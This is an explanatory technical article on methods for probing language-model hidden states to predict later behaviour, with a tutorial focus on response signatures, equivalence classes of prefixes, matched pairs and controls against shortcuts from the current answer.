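# Probing language-model hidden states for future behaviour beyond the current answer

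## What a probe reads, and why the current answer misleads

Probing is a method for finding what information a neural network's internal activity carries. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property of each input from those numbers alone. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Other groups soon applied it to translation systems, sentence encoders and image models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks encode.

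Most early probes looked for a fact about the present input, such as the tense of a sentence or the part of speech of a word. A language model also carries information that matters only if the text continues in a certain way. The model can give the same answer to two inputs but different answers to the question that follows, so a probe for that later behaviour has to detect a difference that the current answer does not show. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) built their experiments in *Hidden APIs in Language Models* around such pairs. The probe is fairly easy to train, but it is harder to work out what a good score means.

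### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller of the two models that Ma and colleagues studied in detail, has 28 layers and uses 1,536 numbers per vector. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per vector.

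Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. In the account given by *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), the components of each layer read from this stream and add their results back into it. Attention reads the vectors at the current position and at all earlier ones, and so moves information between positions. The feed-forward network works only on the vector at its own position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

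$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where each Δ is the vector that one component adds. After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position, multiplies it by a matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls it the "residual stream state". Tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. The experiments rely on this property because it lets a researcher run a prefix, save (or "cache") the hidden state at its last token, and then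 append any instruction without changing the saved vector.

However, the later answer depends on more than the saved vector. While the model processes the appended text, it can attend to every position in the prefix at every layer. A number near the start of the prefix may therefore affect the later answer directly from its own position, without appearing in the saved vector. Ma and colleagues write the later response as a function of the hidden state, but their formula conditions it on the whole prefix.

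Once the states are on disk, the researcher attaches a label to each and fits the probe. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where h is the hidden state, W and b are the weights and constants that training adjusts, and g turns the scores into probabilities when the label is a category. The language model stays frozen throughout and only supplies the vectors. The researcher then scores the probe on examples kept out of its training. Other researchers have taken a high score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of the information, and Belinkov complains that such terms often appear without a definition.

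### Two registers and one answer

A register is a named slot that holds a number. Suppose prefix P sets register A to 3 and register B to 1, while prefix Q sets A to 3 and B to 5. When a user asks for A, a model that follows the text answers 3 after either prefix. When the user writes "add B to A, then report A", it answers 4 after P and 8 after Q. Ma and colleagues use program states like these, which return the same register value now but different values after an increment or a move.

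Even a perfect probe for the current answer outputs 3 for both P and Q, so its output doesn't help predict the response to the addition instruction. If the two prefixes are equally likely, that response has one bit of uncertainty whether or not we know the current answer.

In a more varied data set, the current answer instead makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose A is a whole number from 0 to 9 and B is 0 or 1, with every combination equally likely. The best guess at A+B without knowing either value is right 10 per cent of the time, while the best guess from A alone is right 50 per cent of the time. A probe trained to predict the later response could therefore score 50 per cent by detecting only the current answer, and its score would be mistaken for a discovery about future behaviour. Researchers prevent this by comparing inputs that have the same current answer, as P and Q do.

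Suppose a probe does separate P from Q and predicts 4 for P and 8 for Q. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), which studies whether models encode the paths they did not take, gives three explanations for this kind of success and adds that they can all be true at once. The state may encode relations from which the outcome follows, the model may have worked out the outcome, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct it. For prefix Q, the state would hold 3 and 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, while in the third the probe would do the sum.

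A probe can do the sum with very little machinery. Suppose one weighted sum of the activations, u·h, gives the value of A and another, v·h, gives the value of B. Now give every candidate total s the score

$$s\,(u+v)\cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

Among whole numbers, s = A+B always has the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, so this is a linear probe. It would correctly output 4 and 8 even from states in which the model had not added A and B. If A is 3 in every example, the task is even easier, because the probe only needs to distinguish B=1 from B=5.

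### Four claims inside the word "represents"

Someone who writes that the state after prefix Q "represents" the later answer could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it means for prefix Q |
|---|---|
| Retention | The state differs from the one that B=1 would have produced, so B's value is recoverable from it in principle |
| Computation | The model has already worked out 8, and the state holds the result |
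| Decodability | A probe of a stated type, with a stated amount of training data, predicts 8 from the state |
| Use | The model draws on this information when it answers the later instruction |

Most combinations of these are possible. A state can encode B=5 without encoding 8. It can also encode 8 in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Like the formula above, a probe can predict 8 even when the model never computed it.

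Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that machine learning uses "representation" so loosely that the word no longer picks out anything useful. The paper proposes four conditions that are together sufficient, though perhaps not all necessary, for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, which a chemist could presumably extract. But a person navigating by the map does nothing that concerns ink, so on this account the map represents streets and not ink. Similarly, a probe's score shows that information can be extracted from a hidden state, but not that the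 model uses it.

Sion makes a related distinction between future-directed content, the processing that builds it, and the use of that content to guide a choice, and asks for separate evidence of each.

### Why retention is close to automatic

A language model computes its hidden states deterministically from the prefix, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Randomness enters only when the model samples a token from its final probabilities. *Conditional probing* (2021) includes this determinism in its definition of the probing set-up. A hidden state therefore holds no information about a later response that the prefix doesn't already contain.

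Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn this into a theorem. They measure what the states R reveal about a property T by mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

which is the drop in uncertainty about T for someone who learns R. The data-processing inequality, a standard result, says that processing can lose such information and can never add any. If no two sentences produce the same states, nothing gets lost either, and the states carry exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues called this a "cynical" statement, since it makes the search for information in the states pointless when the text is already to hand.

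They assumed that distinct sentences never share a state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved a version of this for models that generate text from left to right, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The distance between the final states of two different prompts is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw hits with probability zero. For any two given prompts, some choice of weights gives different final states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initialisation therefore avoids collisions, and the paper also proves that gradient descent does not create them.

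Nikolaou and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts and found no two identical last-token states in about 5 billion comparisons. Their recovery algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the states of GPT-2 Small without an error, but it needed the states at every position of a layer. The theorem allows recovery from the final vector alone, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

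The finding that Q's state "contains" B=5 is not very informative, since the prompt contains B=5 and the states preserve the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. They are right that the states retain the information, but a probe may still be unable to decode it. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states in their sample were 0.001 apart. Those states are distinct, but a probe trained on a few thousand examples may well be unable to use such a small difference.

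*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to output probabilities. P and Q may both produce 3, but almost surely with slightly different probabilities. "Same current answer" therefore has to mean the same output token, or probabilities that agree within a stated tolerance.

### What computation can change

If the text already has all the information, the thing left to study is the form it takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in cipher. Ordinary information theory treats it as fully informative about the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues restrict the reader to a set V of permitted prediction rules. They write H_V(Y|X) for the lowest average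 loss (negative log-probability) that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and define the usable information as

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

where ∅ stands for having no input. On this measure computation can create information. Decrypting the message does so, and a model's layers can do so too when they turn text into a vector from which a simple rule gets the answer. A probe's type is thus part of the claim it supports.

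A linear probe can predict the sum of the two registers even if the state stores A and B as separate codes, but it cannot predict whether they are equal from such a state. Suppose each register can hold 3 or 5. With separate codes, the probe's score for "equal" is f(A) + g(B), with any constant folded in. A correct probe needs a positive score for (3,3) and (5,5) and a negative one for (3,5) and (5,3). But the scores for the equal pairs and the scores for the unequal pairs both add up to f(3) + f(5) + g(3) + g(5), which cannot be both positive and negative. So if a linear probe gets all four cases right, something must already have combined the two values in the state it reads.

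Even then, the combination may be incidental. Belinkov reports studies in which probes trained on randomised versions of a model still decoded a good deal of information. Crediting training for a probe's score therefore requires comparing it with the score from an untrained model.

Real measurements also show a gap between what states hold and what a probe extracts from them. In theory, a state that reflects the whole sentence cannot carry less information about a word's part of speech than a fixed vector for that word. Pimentel and colleagues estimated this information in eleven languages by training the strongest probes they could on BERT, an earlier language model. The estimate was higher for BERT's states than for the fixed vectors in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by about 4 per cent of the total uncertainty. They attribute this to the finite training data. They proposed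 that later work properly define "ease of extraction", which is close to what Xu and colleagues had set out to do.

### Use, and the word "causal"

None of this establishes the fourth claim, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and never feed its output back into the model. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' states. In the register example, a probe might decode B=5 at the last token of Q even though the model does the addition by fetching the 5 from the position where the prompt sets B. Researchers can tell whether the model uses the decoded value only by changing the states and observing the output.

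Ma and colleagues call a state's responses to a set of later operations, taken together, its "future causal signature". "Causal structure" here means the way the model's responses change as the experimenter changes the later operation. P and Q differ in causal structure because the addition instruction yields 4 after one and 8 after the other. This is a difference in the model's output for a given input, and it holds whichever internal process produces the two answers. Whether the information a probe decodes causes the model's behaviour is a separate question, which Ma and colleagues investigate in other experiments by altering the hidden states.

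## Choosing the later operations and recording the states

Before recording anything, a researcher has to choose the operations that the model may have to perform later, which together form the operation bank. Ma and colleagues wrote twenty operations for each of their task families and kept four of them out of training. In the register programs, the operations include executing a step, verifying a value, copying a register and updating one. A probe can support claims only about the later behaviour that the bank covers.

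### The response signature

Let x be the prefix, k an operation and K the bank. The model's response to k is its probability distribution over outputs y when k follows x. The response signature is the set of these distributions for the whole bank:

$$\sigma_k(x) = p(y \mid x, k), \qquad \Sigma_K(x) = \{\sigma_k(x) : k \in K\}$$

To measure how far apart two signatures are, Ma and colleagues take the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two responses to each operation and average over the bank. For responses p and q with midpoint m = (p+q)/2, the divergence is

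$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}$$

It ranges from zero, when the responses are identical, to ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, when they have no output in common. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

Take the prefixes P and Q again, which both set register A to 3 but set B to 1 and 5. Suppose that the model answers the addition instruction with 4 at probability 0.9 and 8 at probability 0.1 after P, and the other way round after Q. The midpoint is 0.5 for each answer, the two halves of the formula are equal, and the divergence is

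$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

If the bank also contains "report A", to which the model responds identically after P and Q, the average drops to 0.184. In a bank of twenty operations where only the addition separates P and Q, the average is 0.018. Two states can therefore have a small average divergence and still differ sharply on one operation, so the divergence for each operation is worth reporting too.

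Researchers must also choose what counts as an output. By default, Ma and colleagues compare probabilities over the full vocabulary, but they also try the 100 most likely tokens, the permitted answer tokens alone, and the likelihoods of whole continuations. Probabilities over the full vocabulary reflect phrasing as well as content. Sion asked a model to choose between actions A and B in graph puzzles, and in 75 of 4,200 puzzles without misleading rewards, the model's most likely first word was "To". A full-vocabulary distance would put such a puzzle far from one where the model starts with "A", even if A scores higher than B in both. Sion determined the model's choice from the scores of A and B alone, which removes the effect of phrasing but also discards any probability the model gives to other valid replies.

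### Nerode classes, causal states and predictive states

Researchers defined states by their possible futures long before language models existed, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that they arrived at this idea independently several times.

In automata theory, a machine reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. Two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same result after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which goes back to Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958) and parallel work by John Myhill, states that a finite machine can recognise a set of strings exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite. The smallest such machine has one state per class. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a two-state machine in which reading 0 leaves the state unchanged and reading 1 switches it. The prefixes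 1 and 00111 put that machine in the same state, so any continuation gives the same result after both.

A network's hidden states can preserve much finer distinctions than these classes do. For strings of brackets that must eventually balance, the possible continuations depend only on how many brackets are still open. The 35 valid prefixes of seven brackets therefore fall into four classes, with one, three, five or seven open. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the full prefix from a transformer's hidden states, and reports that the states kept an essentially lossless record of it. The states therefore included distinctions that aren't needed to continue the string.

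Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, uses probabilities instead of the verdict. In 1989 Crutchfield and Young defined a causal state as a group of histories that give the same probability distribution over futures. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, showed that this grouping is the minimal representation consistent with accurate prediction. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) avoids the term "causal state" because readers may confuse it with causality in Judea Pearl's sense, which concerns the effects of interventions.

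The original theory describes processes that nobody acts on. Barnett and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extended it to systems that turn one process into another, which is closer to a model that receives an instruction and responds. Predictive state representations, from Littman, Sutton and Singh's *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), are closer still. The paper defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations, and the test's prediction as the probability of the observations if someone takes the actions. A set of tests describes the state fully if their predictions determine the prediction for every other test.

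Their example has five positions in a row. The "float" action moves the system one step left or right at random, though at either end it may stay put. The "reset" action sends it to the rightmost position. The system outputs 1 only when someone resets it from that position, and 0 otherwise.

| Floats since the last reset | Chance of 1 on resetting now | Chance of 1 on floating once more, then resetting |
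|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The immediate prediction is the same after one float as after two, and only the longer test distinguishes the two cases. Littman and colleagues show that these two tests are enough to predict everything else about the system, although the rule for updating their predictions is nonlinear. If every other prediction must be a weighted sum of the predictions for the chosen tests, their search procedure finds five tests. They also prove that such a linear set never needs more tests than the smallest conventional model has hidden states.

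The search starts from one-step tests and extends them, keeping a new test only if its predictions are not a weighted sum of the kept tests' predictions. An operation bank can be pruned similarly by making a table with one row per prefix and one column per operation, then finding columns that the others determine. This table is much like the system-dynamics matrix from which Singh, James and Rudary (2012) derive predictive tests in *Predictive State Representations*. However, no finite bank is guaranteed to determine a language model's response to everything a user might type.

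### Why a richer bank splits classes

Two prefixes are in the same class if the model responds to every operation in the bank the same way after either prefix. Adding an operation can split a class, since prefixes that agreed on every earlier operation may differ on the new one, but it can't merge two classes, since the earlier differences remain.

Suppose A and B are whole numbers from 0 to 9 and the model always answers correctly. "Report A" sorts the 100 register states into 10 classes. Adding "is B greater than A?" brings the number to 19, because each class splits in two except the one with A = 9. Adding "add B to A, then report A" separates all 100. After that, more questions about the registers can't split the classes, but questions about the wording of the prefix still can. If the bank includes "repeat the text above" and the model copies faithfully, every distinct prefix gets its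 own class, and the signature identifies the text instead of the registers. The bank should therefore contain questions that test the property under study and as little else as possible.

Wang (2026), in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, proves a similar result about training. Two copies of a model can behave identically now but respond differently to further training, and Wang groups copies by those responses. The resulting classes are the coarsest summary that predicts the results of all the declared tests and stays valid as training continues. Following the copies for longer can split a class but never merge two. Wang notes that the summary is complete only relative to the declared tests.

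The argument relies on exact equality, which measured responses don't satisfy, and it can fail once we allow a tolerance. Suppose we treat two states as equivalent when their average divergence is below 0.05. P and Q are then different under a bank that contains only the addition (0.368) but equivalent under the bank of twenty (0.018). Ma and colleagues warn that new operations may split their classes, but with an averaged distance, new operations can also merge classes. Applying the tolerance to the largest divergence in the bank avoids this, since an extra operation can never lower a maximum.

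Even then, a tolerance may not give well-defined classes. If the model gives a certain answer with probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in three states, neighbouring states are about 0.005 nats apart and the first and third are 0.021 apart. With a tolerance of 0.01, the second state matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. Reporting distances is therefore safer than sorting states into groups.

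Missing answers cause the same trouble. States 1 and 2 may agree on the one operation they share, and states 2 and 3 may agree on a different one, while states 1 and 3 disagree on a third operation that was never run on state 2. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026), a study of a small multi-agent model, does not call its 692 classes causal states because its data had such gaps. Ma and colleagues define the measured signature over operations sampled for each state, so the same problem can arise there. Running every operation after every prefix prevents it.

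### Operations that are too short to tell states apart

A large bank of later operations can still miss important differences between states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has room. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet when columns hold 1,000 disks, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has 4 moves, but many sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish them.

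Vafa and colleagues therefore look at what they call the Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states, which is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from one state and illegal from the other. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also accepts after one prefix and rejects after the other. Boundary precision is the share of the model's own boundary that separates the states. The random player's recall is zero for every pair of different boards. They use these measures to check whether the model accepts the same continuations after prefixes that lead to the same state, and whether it finds the right differences when prefixes lead to different states.

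They also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets on the map. The models' next turn was valid nearly 100 per cent of the time, and their internal states appeared to encode the taxi's location. But the street map implied by the models' continuations contained physically impossible streets, and the models' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. A probe for the current location would have made the models' later behaviour look much better than it was.

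For a bank of instructions, the researcher should therefore list the pairs of underlying states that the study has to distinguish, and make sure that at least one operation separates each pair. Drawing operations at random works badly when the operations that separate these states are rare.

### Oracle labels and behavioural labels

Suppose that after Q the model answers the addition instruction with 7, but the correct answer is 8. An oracle, a program that computes the correct answer from the registers, labels the example 8. A behavioural label instead records the model's own output, either as the answer 7 or, better, as its full distribution over answers.

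With oracle labels, the probe's score measures how well it can recover the right answer from the state. The probe could score highly even if the model gets every addition wrong, because it can work out the sum from the separate values of A and B. With behavioural labels, the score measures how well the state predicts what this model will do, including its mistakes, so a claim that a probe predicts behaviour needs behavioural labels. If the model is always right, the two sets of labels are identical, and the score can't distinguish a probe that tracks the model's behaviour from one that tracks the right answer. Only the cases where the model errs can separate them, so it is worth scoring those cases separately.

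Ma and colleagues use a behavioural signature made up of the model's own distributions. Their generator uses the underlying state to check that each continuation is valid. Sion instead uses an oracle program. Each puzzle is a graph with two branches, and the program finds the best first action and the states along each branch. A second program checks the results. Sion's probe targets a state on the branch that the model rejects. The model is prompted only for A or B, so there is no behavioural label for that state.

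Behavioural labels take more computation to collect. Applying all sixteen training operations after each of the 10,600 training prefixes in Ma and colleagues' data would take 169,600 runs, although a run that reuses the cached prefix processes only the new tokens.

The researcher should first check whether the model can do the task. If it answers at random, a probe may have nothing to find, and a low probe score would be weak evidence about what capable models encode. Sion set a threshold of 70 per cent on the easier puzzles, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Qwen3-4B got 9 of 16 right, and Sion stopped work on it under a rule fixed in advance. Two models with about 32 billion parameters also failed, scoring 61.25 and 55 per cent. Gemma-4-31B-it got all 60 right in an independent check, and 48 of 60 on the deeper puzzles used in the main test.

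Sion's check covers only the current choice. A study of later operations has to check that the model can do each one, because a model that reports A perfectly may still fail to add B to it. Sion also removed failures, keeping only the puzzles where the model chose the best action, which left 3,791 of 4,800 in the final test set. Results from a probe trained and scored only on such puzzles don't show whether it works when the model is wrong.

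### The problem with a single position

The signature depends on the whole prefix x, while a typical probe receives one vector h. Ma and colleagues also write the response as p(y | h, k) in the supplement to their paper, as though h alone determined it.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that h almost surely identifies x, so in principle some function of h and k gives the model's response. But that function would have to reconstruct the prefix from h and then run the model on it, whereas the model itself can retrieve the 5 from where the prompt sets B. A probe's failure to find B at the last token is therefore no reason to expect the model to fail at the addition.

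The gap matters more once a researcher changes h. Ma and colleagues compress each state into a short code, rebuild an approximate state from the code, and use the signature distance to judge how much the rebuilt state has lost. To get responses for a rebuilt state, a researcher has to insert it at the recorded position and let the model continue. If all the other positions keep their original vectors, the model may still answer 8 even when the rebuilt state has lost B completely. The distance would then be small and make the compression look better than it is. One control is to insert the average state over many prefixes instead. If the responses hardly change, a small distance for the rebuilt state is only weak evidence that it kept the original's information.

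The final layer is an extreme case because attention at later positions never uses its output. Attention in each layer takes as input only the vectors produced by the previous layer. If the appended text is fixed, a researcher could overwrite the final layer's output at an earlier position without changing the later response. A probe might still predict the response very well from the original vector, because both depend on the same prefix.

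The researcher can partly address this by recording states at several positions, including the tokens that set each register, and treating a probe's score as applying only to the position it reads. Another partial remedy is to block the appended tokens from attending to any prefix position except the recorded one. The response then depends on the prefix only through that position's vectors, at every layer the new tokens read. However, the model was not trained under this restriction, which may itself cause wrong answers.

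### Recording the state before drawing the operation

Ma and colleagues save the hidden state before choosing the operation, so that the operation's name can't leak into the state. Tokens attend only backwards, so a state taken from the right position, before the name, couldn't contain the name anyway. Saving the state first rules out taking it from a later position by mistake, but leaks can still arise in other ways.

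An opening instruction such as "you will be asked to add the registers" puts the operation into every state that follows. The choice of operation can also depend on the prefix. If the generator asks for addition only when B is large, a probe given the operation as input gets information about B from that input alone. Predictive state representations rule this out by treating actions in tests as interventions, not observations (*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, 2009). In practice, the researcher draws operations at random, independently of the prefix, or runs all of them.

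Tokenisation can cause a subtler error. Many tokenisers merge characters across the boundary between two strings, so the last token of the prefix may change when the operation's text follows it. The saved state would then belong to a token sequence that the model never processes in the later run. Tokenising the prefix and the operation separately, then joining the token lists, prevents this.

The last token of the prefix is the natural position to start with, because its state can draw on all the preceding text. The best layer has to be found by experiment. Sion saved 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers for each puzzle, about 3.4 gigabytes for 4,800 puzzles, and searched 17 of them on development data. Ma and colleagues likewise chose their layer on validation data and fixed it before testing.

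Choosing the layer on the test data would inflate the score. Suppose a yes-or-no probe is guessing at all 17 layers and the test set has 100 examples. Each score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 50 per cent, and if the layers were independent, the best score would average about 59 per cent. Real layers resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller, but not zero. Ma and colleagues also recommend publishing the whole curve over layers, so readers can see whether the chosen layer is on a broad plateau or a narrow peak that may be noise.

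### Splitting the data and checking the recordings

Running twenty operations after each of 1,000 prefixes gives 20,000 rows. All twenty rows for a prefix contain the same hidden state, because the researcher recorded it before the operation. If 80 per cent of the rows are randomly assigned to training, almost every state in the test set also appears in training. A flexible probe can then memorise that a particular vector goes with B=5 and answer a new operation correctly without learning anything that carries over to new prefixes.

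Ma and colleagues therefore keep all branches of one prefix in the same split. Sion keeps whole families together, where a family is 16 variants of one puzzle with changes such as renamed nodes or reordered rules. Training used 226 families and validation used 74. The separate test set shares no node names with either. For register programs, the group to keep together is the underlying state and every rewording of it.

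This kind of split tests whether a probe works on new states. To test it on new operations, the researcher has to leave some operations out of training altogether, as Ma and colleagues did with four per family. Testing it on new wording requires held-out templates. A good score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

The saved vectors have to be the ones the model computed. Sion reran 20 puzzles in each recording session and required the vectors to match bit for bit. Sion also recomputed the score of every vocabulary token from the saved final vectors and allowed a difference of at most 0.25 from the model's own scores. The largest difference on the development data was 0.205. Small differences can still change a result when two tokens are nearly tied. Sion's first recording session stopped because the most likely first token had changed in this way, although the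 choice between A and B had not.

Repeating the later responses also makes sense in a study of signatures. The researcher can run the same prefix and operation from the cache and again from scratch, perhaps with different batch sizes, and compute the divergence between the two responses. If the model is undecided between two answers, a shift of 0.25 in one score moves the probabilities from 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.56 and 0.44, a divergence of roughly 0.002 nats. Differences between prefixes that are no larger than the divergence between repeat runs may be due only to rounding.

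## Matching current answers to remove shortcuts

A probe for later behaviour can score well by detecting only the current answer. In an invented data set of 1,000 prefixes, the model would answer one yes-or-no question immediately after each prefix and a different one later.

| | Later answer: no | Later answer: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Current answer: no | 400 | 100 |
| Current answer: yes | 100 | 400 |

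The two later answers are equally common, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. But a probe that detects the current answer and predicts that the later answer will be the same is right 80 per cent of the time. If the researcher keeps only 100 prefixes for each combination of current and later answer, each current answer is paired with both later answers equally often, and the same probe's accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

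### How much the current answer gives away

Let H be the hidden state, A the current answer and F the later answer. If the state determines the current answer, then

$$I(H;F) = I(A;F) + I(H;F \mid A)$$

Here I(A;F) is what the current answer reveals about the later one, and I(H;F|A) is what the state adds for someone who already knows the current answer. The equation follows from expanding the information that H and A jointly carry about F in two ways:

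$$I(A;F) + I(H;F \mid A) = I(H;F) + I(A;F \mid H)$$

When the hidden state H determines the current answer A, A adds no information once H is known, so the last term is zero. Pimentel and colleagues prove the same result for any function of the state, which they call a control function.

In the invented data, the later answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. For someone who knows the current answer, the remaining uncertainty is

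$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.722 \text{ bits}$$

so I(A;F) is 0.278 bits. The state could add up to 0.722 bits, but a probe that extracts 0.278 bits may have found only the current answer. In the balanced data I(A;F) is zero, and whatever the probe extracts comes from the other term.

The final layer's state at the last token determines the model's most likely next token, because the model computes that token from this vector alone. At earlier layers, the model can still draw on information from other positions, so the equation there relies on different prompts having different states. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that they almost surely do. The equation fails if the researcher samples A at random from the model's probabilities, since the state doesn't determine the outcome of the draw.

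### Matched pairs and balanced classes

The prefixes P and Q are a matched pair because both set register A to 3 but give B different values. Ma and colleagues call it a semantic collision when two prefixes have the same current answer but different response signatures. A generator can also give both prefixes the same template, names and length, so that they differ in little besides the value of B.

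Balancing within answer classes requires less control over the data. The researcher groups existing prefixes by current answer and makes the later answers equally common in each group. In the invented data, this means discarding 600 of the 1,000 prefixes. The researcher can instead keep them all and give each prefix in the two large cells a quarter of the weight of each prefix in the small cells. The effective sample size is then about 640 by the usual formula. However, the groups may still differ in other ways, such as prompt length, that a generator would have held fixed.

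The test data must be balanced, or the shortcut inflates the score. The training data should be balanced too, because a probe trained on the original 1,000 prefixes learns to rely partly on the current answer. It may then do badly on balanced test data even if the state has a usable signal about the later answer.

A researcher can also leave the test data unbalanced and compute the score within each answer class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. The paper tests whether image embeddings, the vectors that a network produces for images, contain information about one label beyond what another label already provides. It computes the AUROC separately for each value of the known label and averages the results, weighting each class by its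 number of positive–negative pairs. A probe that detects only the current answer gives every example in a class the same score, so its average is exactly 0.5.

On the pooled data, the current answer alone gives an AUROC of 0.8. He et al. prove that if the vectors add nothing to the known label, no probe can score higher than the label alone. A higher score therefore shows that the vectors contain additional information, but a lower score doesn't rule it out. In their study of chest X-rays, they removed the linear trace of chest tubes from the embeddings, then tried to detect whether a patient had a tube. The pooled score was below what the diagnosis alone would give, yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They recommend checking each class separately, because an average can hide a class in which the probe does well.

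### The 50 per cent bound

Matched pairs come with a guarantee about every feature that is identical in both members. Sion states it for pairs of puzzle worlds. Let z be everything a decoder receives, and suppose z is the same in both worlds while the correct answer is y in one and y′ in the other. A deterministic decoder must output the same answer g(z) twice. It cannot equal both y and y′, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[g(z)=y] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[g(z)=y'] \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

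where each bracket counts 1 if the equation inside is true and 0 otherwise. A decoder that chooses at random does no better on average. It outputs y with some probability q and y′ with some probability q′, and its expected accuracy is (q+q′)/2, which is at most one half because q+q′ cannot exceed 1. The only condition is that its random choices carry no information about which world it is in.

The 50 per cent bound holds for any size of decoder and any amount of training data. If a probe reliably scores above it on matched pairs, the probe must be using something that differs between the members of each pair. That could still be the digit 5 in the prompt, because the bound covers only the inputs that the researcher has held fixed. Sion therefore warns that a score above the bound does not show that a model simulates the future.

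The bound also provides a check on the experiment. Tokens attend only backwards, so if the prompts for P and Q are identical up to the value of B, the states before that point are identical too. A probe on those states should score at most 50 per cent, apart from sampling error and tiny numerical differences between runs. If it scores clearly higher, information has leaked into the recordings or labels.

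Both members of each pair must have equal weight. Suppose a quality filter removes one member from 20 of 100 pairs. A decoder could then get one prefix right in each of the 80 complete pairs and all 20 unpaired prefixes, which is 100 out of 180, or 55.6 per cent. Dropping the unpaired prefixes restores the 50 per cent bound.

Both members of a pair also belong in the same split. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that has memorised the first will tend to predict the same later answer for the second, since their states are similar. That prediction is wrong because the pair was chosen to have different later answers, so a score well below 50 per cent can be a sign that pairs were divided between the splits.

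A stricter score requires the probe to get both members of a pair right. Sion found in simulations that the chance rate for this score can reach 50 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent expected from two independent guesses. A probe that always gives the two members opposite answers, for reasons unrelated to the target, gets both right half the time. Sion therefore compared the accuracy on individual worlds with 50 per cent and used whole families of puzzles as the units of the significance test.

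### Conditional probing

When matched pairs are hard to find, a researcher can give the current answer to the probe and measure what the state adds. Hewitt and colleagues proposed this in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on a baseline B together with the state and another on B alone, with zeros in place of the state, and subtract:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}([B; H]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

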